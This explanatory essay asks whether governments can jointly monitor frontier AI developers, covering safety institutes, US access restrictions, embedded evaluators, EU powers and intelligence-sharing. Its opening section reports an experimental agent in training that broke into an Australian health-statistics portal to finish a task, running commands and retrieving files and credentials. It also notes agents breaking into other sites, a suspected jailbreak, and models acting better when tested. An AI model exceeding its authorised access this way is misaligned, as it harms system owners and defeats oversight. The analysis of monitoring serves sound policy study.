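# Can several governments jointly monitor frontier AI developers?

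## What joint monitoring of AI developers would involve

In joint monitoring, several governments collect information about *frontier developers*, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and share what they learn. Nearly all of these companies are American or Chinese. Other governments know roughly what the companies publish and what the American and Chinese governments choose to share. Some of them want to know more because the newest systems now act on computers all over the world. Parts of such an arrangement already exist, mostly as voluntary testing agreements. People disagree about whether these could grow into something governments can rely on, chiefly because even close allies keep secrets from one another and sometimes steal each other's.

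### The Medicare portal incident

Australia has no frontier developer, but on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Canberra) an OpenAI agent opened non-public files behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own. This one was an experimental model in internal training, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. Its task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to OpenAI's statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays at length, the model had difficulty getting the figure, found a way into the service and, without authorisation, ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own.

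The direct harm was small. The portal held no individual medical records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. The delay in notifying Australia is more instructive. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August and its notice to Canberra to 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI was therefore unaware of the breach for 54 days, then knew about it for 30 days before telling Australia. It found the breach only while reviewing old training runs, a search it began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a US platform for sharing AI models, in July.

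After OpenAI notified the Australian government, another nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI wrote at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, found the message in a daily check the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-compiled digest of other outlets' reporting, adds that Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the notice. If that is right, high-level contact with the company did not remove the need for a reporting channel.

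The Australian government still did not know enough after receiving the email. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, AP reported. OpenAI's account also changed. In the email, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in its public statement at the end of September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. There may be an innocent explanation, as the email may have meant patients' credentials and the review was still running. To settle the point, an official would need the step-by-step record of the agent's actions, which belongs to OpenAI.

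Each of the delays has a different remedy. A duty to report would shorten the 30 days but not the 54, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Shortening the 54 days would require someone to monitor the agents while they work, which OpenAI says it now does. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that real-time alarms had allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. Foreign access would not have shortened the last nine days, because the Australian government caused that delay itself.

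### Home governments, partner governments and testing bodies

A developer's *home government* is the government of the country where the developer is based. A *partner government* is any other government that takes part in joint monitoring of that developer. The same government can be the home government for one company and a partner for another. The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China is home to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. In a scheme that covered both groups, each government would be a partner for the other country's companies. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company is in California. France is home to Mistral, the best-known European developer, though few people would rank it level with the American leaders.

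A home government can legislate for the company, search its premises and summon its executives, while a partner government has only persuasion and whatever pressure access to its market gives it. Australia got its parliamentary hearing, but Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon instead, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). But a home government may want to shield a national champion or keep what it knows for its own use.

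*Monitoring* is the continuing collection of information about what a developer builds, tests and runs. *Verification* is the narrower task of checking whether a specific claim or commitment is true. For example, Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the Australian inquiry that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar cases on Australian sites, Infobae reported. Such statements are useful, and a government that gathers them regularly is doing a modest form of monitoring. To verify this one, someone outside Anthropic would have to learn how the company searched, what it counted as a similar case and whether the records were complete.

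*Safety institutes*, government bodies that test advanced AI models, are best placed to do either. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Commerce Department houses the American equivalent, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Both test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The EU AI Office has a stronger legal basis. It is part of the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can demand documents from companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, evaluate the models and impose fines. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia have smaller institutes.

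Safety institutes mostly test models before release, but OpenAI had no plans to release the model that got into the portal in the Medicare case. An institute that tested every product before launch would never have seen it. Legal powers that apply to models on the market may not cover such a model either.

### Three levels of ambition

People who call for joint monitoring can mean different things by it, and much of the disagreement about whether it is feasible comes from confusing these meanings.

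The least ambitious version is an exchange of test results and incident reports. A developer or a safety institute writes down what it found, in an agreed format, and sends it to a known address in each participating capital within a fixed time. Australia is moving in this direction. The review it ordered after the incident was meant to inform, among other things, its work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting", according to the *Terms of Reference* the Prime Minister's department issued in September. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The relevant one, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", although Infobae presented compulsory reporting as settled. The deadline, the penalties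 and the definition of an incident are still undecided.

Companies may not resist an exchange of reports much. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere. A developer gives up little in such an exchange because it writes the report itself. But this also means that the company decides what was serious enough to mention and describes it in its own terms, and the recipients learn nothing about what it overlooked, which can be a lot. In late September, Metz, Stone and Bleiberg reported in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments, about possible effects of its models on their systems, and that its review would take months more.

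Continuing access goes further by letting officials from several governments return to a developer repeatedly, examine models that the company uses only internally, read activity logs and question staff. They no longer depend on the company to notice a problem first. In the Medicare case, officials watching OpenAI's training runs live might have shortened the 54 days, but only if they had the staff and software to find one intrusion among what OpenAI described as "billions" of runs.

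This kind of access could expose valuable secrets to outsiders. The most valuable are the *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. Logs are sensitive too. The record of the June intrusion, for example, contained a working method of breaking into an Australian government server. If OpenAI's models did similar things to other governments' systems, an inspector with full access to the logs could find weaknesses in the networks of several countries, including friendly ones. Developers and home governments will therefore insist on *managed access*, which is inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. An inspector might see only the log entries that concern one country's websites.

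The most ambitious version of joint monitoring is to verify a binding limit, such as a cap on how much *compute* (the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models) a company may use to train a model. When governments exchange incident reports, the reports they receive are useful even if others are missing, but a single undeclared training run can defeat the purpose of a limit. The party that breaks the limit also has every reason to hide it. Inspectors therefore have to establish that no prohibited run took place at any site, including sites nobody has told them about.

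The measure of success is therefore *detection probability*, the chance that monitoring reveals a violation that has occurred. Suppose one inspection has a 30 per cent chance of exposing a forbidden training run. If each inspection succeeds or fails independently of the others, five inspections have a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because inspections can fail for the same reason. If the run takes place in a building that is missing from the inspectors' list, the chance of detecting it is zero however many listed buildings they visit.

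A binding limit also needs arrangements that an exchange of reports does not. Governments that distrust one another's inspectors may prefer a *joint inspectorate*, which answers to all of them. If even joint inspectors are not allowed to see the underlying data, the governments may need an *information barrier*, a device or procedure that measures something secret but reveals only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Someone must also decide what happens when the answer is no. OpenAI's own search gives a rough idea of the work involved. The company owned all the records, had its own engineers to read them and by September had a strong public reason to be thorough, yet it still expected to need months. An outside inspectorate would start with less access, and its host might not cooperate.

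### The sceptical argument

The case against joint monitoring is short:

1. To learn anything that matters about a frontier developer, governments must share secrets, both the developer's and those of their own intelligence services.
2. Governments withhold secrets even from their allies.
3. They also spy on their allies, so every foreign inspector is a possible thief.
4. Each government will therefore share too little and admit too few outsiders, and joint monitoring will fail.

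The argument is serious, and its premises about withholding and stealing describe ordinary behaviour among intelligence services. Under *originator control*, one of their basic norms, a service may pass on intelligence only with the consent of the service that supplied it. A government that learns something alarming about a developer from an ally may therefore be unable to tell the other members of a monitoring group.

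The argument's premise and conclusion are its weaker parts. How much secrecy governments must give up depends on how ambitious the monitoring is. An incident report like the one in the Medicare case does contain a secret, since OpenAI showed the Australian government the vulnerability the agent had found, but that secret loses most of its value once the owner repairs the server. Sharing such a report with a dozen governments two weeks later would do Australia little harm. Access to weights and logs would require giving up more secrecy. The conclusion that governments would share "too little" also needs a standard of comparison. Allies who hold back half of what they know may still be far better informed together than any one of them alone, which could be enough to warn each other of incidents but nowhere near enough to enforce a limit.

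One test of the claim that monitoring needs shared secrets is the access to developers that foreign governments have so far gained and then lost. The claim also depends on how much an outsider can learn by measuring chips and data centres, and on how well managed access and information barriers work for inspecting AI models. The history of allied intelligence sharing bears on the premise about withholding. The record of spying between allies, and of inspections that governments used as cover for spying, bears on the premise about theft.

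Whether joint monitoring can work without complete trust between governments depends partly on whether several incomplete and partly suspect bodies of evidence can add up to a reliable finding. Governments that did not fully trust one another have cooperated before. Several jointly oversee SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, and rely on one another's work when they certify aircraft. Partners in Western Europe and South America have inspected each other's most sensitive military and nuclear facilities. Current proposals for an AI monitoring body, including calls for an international one, have to show that it could reach a decision without complete trust.

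## How foreign governments gain and lose access to a developer

A partner government has no authority over a company in California, but it might learn about that company's models in four ways. The company may let a safety institute test them, or it may admit outside evaluators, whose published findings governments can read. The EU has given itself legal powers over developers that sell in Europe. The company's home government could also accept a treaty that admits foreign inspectors, though no such treaty exists for AI. Most foreign government access so far has depended on companies' goodwill, and in September 2026 the White House interrupted Britain's access just by asking two companies to hold back.

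### Testing by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Its website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which makes it part of a ministry. It is not a regulator. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that Parliament would have to legislate to change this.

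The company therefore chooses which model to send, when to send it, and whether to switch off the safeguards first so that testers can see what the model would do without them. In return for giving access, developers learn about flaws that criminals might otherwise find first. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AISI's tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

Other countries have set up similar institutes, which have run some tests jointly but also depend on what companies are willing to supply. Australia has a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, but such memoranda normally create no legal duty, and this one could not help Australian officials get records from OpenAI.

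Either party can end an arrangement like this whenever it likes. The events of 2026 showed that the home government can end it too.

### The American restrictions of 2026

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version of the more powerful Mythos, which Anthropic had offered to security researchers on a limited basis. According to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, American officials suspected that a jailbreak could bypass Fable 5's protections against hacking. Anthropic disputed this. It had no technical way to sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

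The European Commission replied that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Days later, The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reported that talks on restoring access were continuing. The shutdown was temporary, and the order concerned the use of the models, not their inspection. But a foreign tester is also a foreign national using the model, so an order like this one stops testing too unless officials write in an exception for safety institutes.

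In September AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic explained that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint, which relayed Politico's reporting. De Zoete added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

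On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (republished in Business Standard). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interprets the request as covering the models launched on 22 September. If that is right, the public learned of the request only after AISI had lost its chance to test those models before release.

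Washington said it wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. That concern has some basis, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software will find them in American software, and whoever has the model first can exploit those flaws first. An unnamed senior official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", Mint reported. That claim is harder to accept, because Bloomberg described the request as a change of policy and AISI had tested Astra before release only weeks earlier, though US agencies may have finished with Astra by then. It is also unclear whether the White House was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1. Mint presents it as Anthropic following the request, while Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

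Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, was in New York that week to propose a leading role for AISI and a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its objection and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change in a speech the next day. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives, while the Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports, but AISI had been without Mythos 5.1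 for longer.

Neither the request nor its withdrawal changed any law, and the companies are as free as before to refuse AISI a model. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit reported that he was nevertheless "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. British ministers have some reason for caution, since the US Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, a year after the two countries had finished building the atomic bomb together.

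On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in mid-November, treat access as restored but advise the institute to build up work that does not depend on access, such as research on verification and standards for private firms that test AI.

### Evaluators inside the company

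Even without interruptions, testing before release covers only part of a developer's work, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues in detail. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from a much earlier stage of development than the final version that outsiders usually test. Some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, and their severity depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors every use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo has an interest in this argument because its business is evaluating models and it wanted the role the paper describes, but the Medicare case supports it.

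As a remedy, Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to take in a team of them. He offered desks, access badges, a view of training and safety procedures, and the right to publish key findings without editorial control (Ough 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.

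In October, Anthropic began giving employee-level access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they cover.

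Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the most generous terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but may still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, started in the lowest tier.

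What a foreign government would learn from such a team depends on what the team may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives one early indication. METR, a nonprofit, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers learned that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, but they learned little about why. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would have given other developers "a roadmap"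 for going faster. That is a fair point, and it would apply to almost anything a monitor most wants to know. McCandlish also said that this assessment was separate from the embedded scheme, so later reports may be less heavily redacted.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. To assess how well the models behave, METR gets the records of one training run, OpenAI's largest to date that used reinforcement learning (training by reward for success at tasks), and sets its own priorities within that run. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo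 can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

The companies choose the evaluators and in some cases pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, the consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds that work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic largely agrees on the principle. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially.

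A partner government has no role in any of these arrangements. It reads the same redacted report as everyone else, though its officials can at least learn what to ask for from a public list of redactions. The company can end the arrangement, and the home government could disrupt it. An order like the one of 12 June would shut out every non-American member of an embedded team unless it exempted evaluators.

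### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

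The accord gives foreign governments nothing directly, since none of the four layers includes them. The signatories do not have to publish the audits, and the accord puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, so even American officials gained no right to read the audits.

On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the companies to set dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce how it will put controls in place. Board committees are to meet and minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House statement, as CNA summarised it, again had no role for other governments. The Business Times reported that the task force told developers in October that they must report security incidents with their models. That step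 also gave other governments no role, and it may mean that the US government hears about the next intrusion abroad before Canberra or London does.

The accord could still help partner governments indirectly. If the companies keep to it, every signatory, including Google, Meta and xAI, will have had an outsider look at its controls by early 2027. Once the audit reports exist, a government can require a company to share its report as a condition of a public contract, and the European Commission may be able to demand the reports.

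### Legal powers tied to the European market

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models against any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. Under Article 93 it can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide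 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, the EU's powers are much stronger than anything AISI has. A developer can decline a British request without legal penalty, but refusing the EU could cost it hundreds of millions of euros. The powers don't depend on the company's consent, and only EU legislators can repeal them.

The weak point is that the Act's coverage depends on a company putting its model on the European market. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before then, so a model like the one in the Medicare case probably falls outside it. The developer of the most capable models may well use them internally for months before selling them, and it can avoid an evaluation of a particular model by not offering that model in Europe.

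The home government can have the same effect. In the June shutdown, an order from Washington removed Fable 5 from Europe, and the Commission could only protest. The Commission's enforcement powers, which began seven weeks later, allow it to take a model off the European market but would not have let it keep Fable 5 available.

Confidentiality would also limit joint monitoring built on the Act. The Commission must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, so it could not simply forward what it learned to Japan or Australia. But the EU is itself a group of governments, and the Commission can act for all 27 members with one set of questions, so the developer avoids 27 separate inspections and no member has to build its own testing team.

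### A treaty accepted by the home government

A treaty could cover things the AI Act cannot, including models that a company never sells. The developer's home government would grant inspectors access by joining the treaty, which would specify what they may see.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because it gives inspectors the right to visit commercial chemical plants, including American ones. Congress had to pass an implementing law in 1998 before the inspectors could enter plants in the United States. If a plant's owner refuses entry, US officials must obtain a warrant. The law also allows the president to refuse an inspection that he judges may threaten national security. A treaty on AI would probably need similar legislation before an inspector could enter a data centre in Texas, and American legislators would surely want a similar exception. An exception that broad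 would allow a president to block the inspections that matter most.

A government can also leave the convention, but it must give 90 days' notice and state its reasons. Partners would still lose their access, but they would know beforehand and could treat the notice itself as a warning. AISI had no comparable protection in September.

The current obstacle is political. Trump has rejected coordinated global regulation, and a treaty without the United States would not cover most of the important AI developers.

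### What partner governments can bargain with

The Decoder reported that Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe will not manage to build competitors to Mythos or Fable 5 and should bargain for access to the American models. He proposes contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade. Other researchers would rather build European models. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin said that Europe needs its own because the US can switch off American ones at any time. Both proposals address Europe's ability to use AI, which is a separate problem from monitoring developers. A strong European model would make Europe less dependent on OpenAI, but Europeans still would not know what OpenAI was training. Röttger's approach is closer to what governments need if they want to monitor American developers.

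The EU's most obvious asset is the size of its market, which gives it leverage over companies that want the revenue. In September, though, the obstacle was the White House, and a fine on Anthropic would not have changed the National Cyber Director's mind. Threatening to restrict trade would put pressure on the White House, but carrying out the threat would be costly. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warned that losing access to strong AI in a diplomatic conflict could seriously damage the European economy. He had an American cut-off in mind, but the damage would be much the same if Europe shut the models out itself. A threat to do so becomes less believable as more businesses rely on the models.

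A government has some control over data centres on its territory. It can attach conditions to planning permission and grid connections, and its courts have jurisdiction over the building. Setting conditions works best before construction, while the developer is still choosing a country and the host has something scarce to offer. Europe has little to offer. Geiping said that it lacks large data centres and enough electricity, and that power generation in Germany has fallen back to its 1985 level. A government that controls the site may still not know what the developer is working on, since the developer can train its models at home and use the foreign site only to serve customers.

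Control over chip-making equipment gives foreign governments their strongest leverage, but it is also the hardest to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that factories need for the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. If the Dutch government stopped exports, every frontier developer would eventually suffer, but the chips already in data centres would go on working for years. The United States could also retaliate by restricting the supply of parts for the machines' light source, some of which ASML develops and builds in San Diego. No Dutch government would risk that for a few weeks' early access to a model. The threat might have some influence in negotiations over a binding limit on training, where the stakes are higher and the talks would take years.

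Skill at testing models is a gentler form of influence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them American, already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. Developers who send a model to AISI get useful work for free, and US agencies benefit when British testers find a flaw in a model that Americans use. This appeal may fade because METR, other nonprofits and US agencies increasingly offer the same service. Accounts of the October reversal attribute it to lobbying and a royal summit, so they do not settle whether AISI's testing skill mattered.

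Britain is also taking help from the companies it tests. On 24 October, along with the money for AISI, the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, mostly in credits for using their models. According to the lab's founding description, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, both companies also promised the lab "trusted access", in OpenAI's case to its most capable relevant models. The lab will be independent of AISI, and its staff will use the models for biology, not examine how the companies build them. Still, a minister who wants to press OpenAI for its training logs would now have to consider the company's £100 million contribution. The government also has a personal link to Anthropic through Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on the company's behalf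 and used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser, as Reid (2026) notes in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*.

Governments would bargain better as a group. The EU could bring its market, the Netherlands its chipmaking machines and Britain its testers, and Washington would find it harder to placate them one at a time. So far they have mostly negotiated alone. In October, Narayan won what NDTV Profit called "preferential access" for AISI, which did nothing for Australia or Japan. A government with such access has reason to be careful with it, and could lose it by passing on what its testers had learned.

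## How allied intelligence services share and withhold information

A government that learns something about an AI developer from its testers or spies has to decide which partners to tell. Intelligence services have made such decisions under written rules for eighty years. They share because none can cover the world alone. The Republic of Agora (2025) gives the example of Estonia, whose service has many Russian speakers and has long concentrated on Russia. It also quotes a former head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service who called intelligence "a team sport". A group monitoring AI developers would have similar reasons to share information, since one member might know where a company's chips went while another had tested its models.

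### From collection to an ally's desk

Suppose the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, picks up a message suggesting that a foreign developer is training a large model at an undisclosed site. An analyst turns the message into a report and classifies it by how much harm its disclosure would do. That harm depends mostly on the source, because although the data centre may be visible from the road, the report would also reveal that the NSA can read the developer's messages.

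The analyst then adds markings that limit who may read the report. NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") bars even allied officers who work in the same building. A more permissive marking lists the countries that may receive the report, often the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). ORCON, the American marking for originator control, requires even other American agencies to ask the NSA before they pass the report on or use it in their own papers.

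If the United States wants Britain to know, the NSA prepares a version that hides the source. Often the analyst has already written one in the original report, below a "tear line" that marks where the less classified text begins. The British version might state that the developer is probably training a model at a named site and give a level of confidence, but leave out the message. A liaison officer or a secure network delivers it. Britain must protect the report to an agreed standard and ask the United States before sharing it with Australia or a joint inspectorate.

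All this protects the source but leaves the reader unable to judge its reliability. The British official can't tell whether the original message was a firm order or a manager's boast. Allies have made serious mistakes this way. *The Social Ties that Bind* (Tuinier, Brocades Zaalberg and Rietjens, 2022) cites the fabricated claims about Iraqi biological weapons that reached American decision-makers through the German service between 2000 and 2002. Neither service meant to deceive the other, but the claims came from one man, and the Germans did not let CIA officers question him until 2004, a year after the invasion of Iraq.

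Corbett and Danoy, in *Beyond NOFORN*, want the United States to drop the NOFORN marking entirely for Five Eyes representatives working in its intelligence agencies. They also suggest that allies agree jointly on what to collect and make more use of open sources. Dropping NOFORN would help only the four other Five Eyes countries, leaving out Japan, France and the Netherlands. Joint collection requirements look more useful for AI, because an analyst who knows from the start that six governments need an answer can write the report so that all six may read it. Information from open sources can be shared without removing anything.

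### What the Five Eyes promised one another

The Five Eyes grew out of the UKUSA agreement on signals intelligence, which Britain and the United States signed in March 1946. According to the NSA, the two countries extended it to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, and it is still the foundation of Anglo-American cooperation in signals intelligence. The two governments kept the text secret until 2010.

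Each party promised to supply its communications intelligence to the other "without request and as a matter of routine", according to Associated Press' *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. This covered everything from intercepted traffic to the results of codebreaking. A party could exclude something only if the other agreed, and both declared that they would keep exclusions to a minimum.

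The agreement was looser about methods. Either party could withhold a technique when its special interests required it, but it had to notify the other and describe the technique well enough to convey its significance. A monitoring group could copy this rule, so that a government would know when a report left something out and could ask about it or put less weight on the conclusion.

The two governments also agreed on how to protect what they exchanged. NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* lists joint regulations on security and dissemination dated 26 February 1946, before the signing. Common rules let each service hand over material without first checking how the other would store it. AI safety institutes that want to exchange sensitive test results will need similar rules, though these could be much simpler.

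In practice the partners still withheld some intelligence. Walsh's *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* lists intelligence on bilateral or commercial issues, sensitive counterintelligence (work against foreign spies) and anything that came from a third state. The commercial exception is a problem for AI monitoring, because much of what a partner government wants to know about OpenAI or Google is commercial. The agreement also covered only foreign communications, which it defined to exclude those of the two parties' own countries. The Five Eyes are therefore well placed to pool intelligence about DeepSeek or Alibaba, but their oldest and broadest sharing agreement does not entitle Britain or Australia to information about American developers.

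### Why withholding can pay

Services withhold intelligence for reasons besides protecting sources. Walsh writes that either side can cheat. A sender may invent intelligence, exaggerate the quality of its sources, or suppress a fact that might lead the recipient to adopt a policy the sender dislikes. A recipient may pass the material to a third country or lose it to a spy in its own ranks. Services also trade intelligence for other benefits. According to Walsh, Britain kept sharing after 1945 partly because it hoped for American help with atomic weapons. Tuinier and colleagues observe that services tend to share second-class information and keep the best, which leaves all of them worse off than full cooperation would.

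Game theory can show when this happens, and Don Munton and Karima Fredj, among others, have applied it to intelligence sharing. In the table below, two services each decide whether to share their best material. The first number in each cell is the benefit to service A, and the second is the benefit to service B. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
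| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single exchange, A scores one point more by withholding than by sharing, whatever B does. If B shares, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B withholds, A gets 1 instead of 0. B faces the same choice, so both withhold and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by sharing.

Services have less reason to withhold information when they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that a service that catches its partner withholding will itself withhold for good. The partner gains one point in the round when it withholds, but once caught it gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round. If the relationship has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round, it will last nine more rounds on average, so being caught loses the partner 18 points. Withholding is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below one in 18, or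 about 6 per cent. If the chance of survival is only 50 per cent, the relationship will last one more round on average, and being caught loses the partner 2 points. Sharing is then stable only if the chance of detection is at least 50 per cent.

Nobody can measure these quantities for real services, but the comparison helps explain why the Five Eyes have shared so much with so little ability to check on one another. They expect the alliance to last. A new monitoring group that might not survive the next election in Washington would need much better ways to catch members who withhold information.

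Sharing intelligence is harder in larger groups. Tuinier and colleagues point out that as a group grows, its members have more trouble seeing where information came from and whether everyone is contributing. Some members will be tempted to take without giving, and each additional member could leak. Services therefore have reason to prefer exchanges between two countries, and a monitoring body with a dozen members would start at a disadvantage.

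Members can improve matters by sharing information that others can check. *National Responses to Transnational Terrorism* (Jensen, 2012) models two countries that face the same terrorist threat and each gather their own intelligence about it. If both can share verifiably, there is an equilibrium in which they share everything and neither would gain by changing course alone. The model does not guarantee that two real countries would reach this equilibrium, but test results on AI models are easier to verify than reports from a secret agent. If Britain tells Japan that an AI model can break into a certain kind of server, Japanese testers can repeat the test rather than trust Britain, provided the developer or its home government gives them access to the same model.

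### Supervising an ally

Walsh mainly examines why governments share intelligence with partners they distrust. He explains it by hierarchy, in which a dominant state supervises its partner's service closely enough to notice cheating and gives the partner money, protection or its own intelligence in return.

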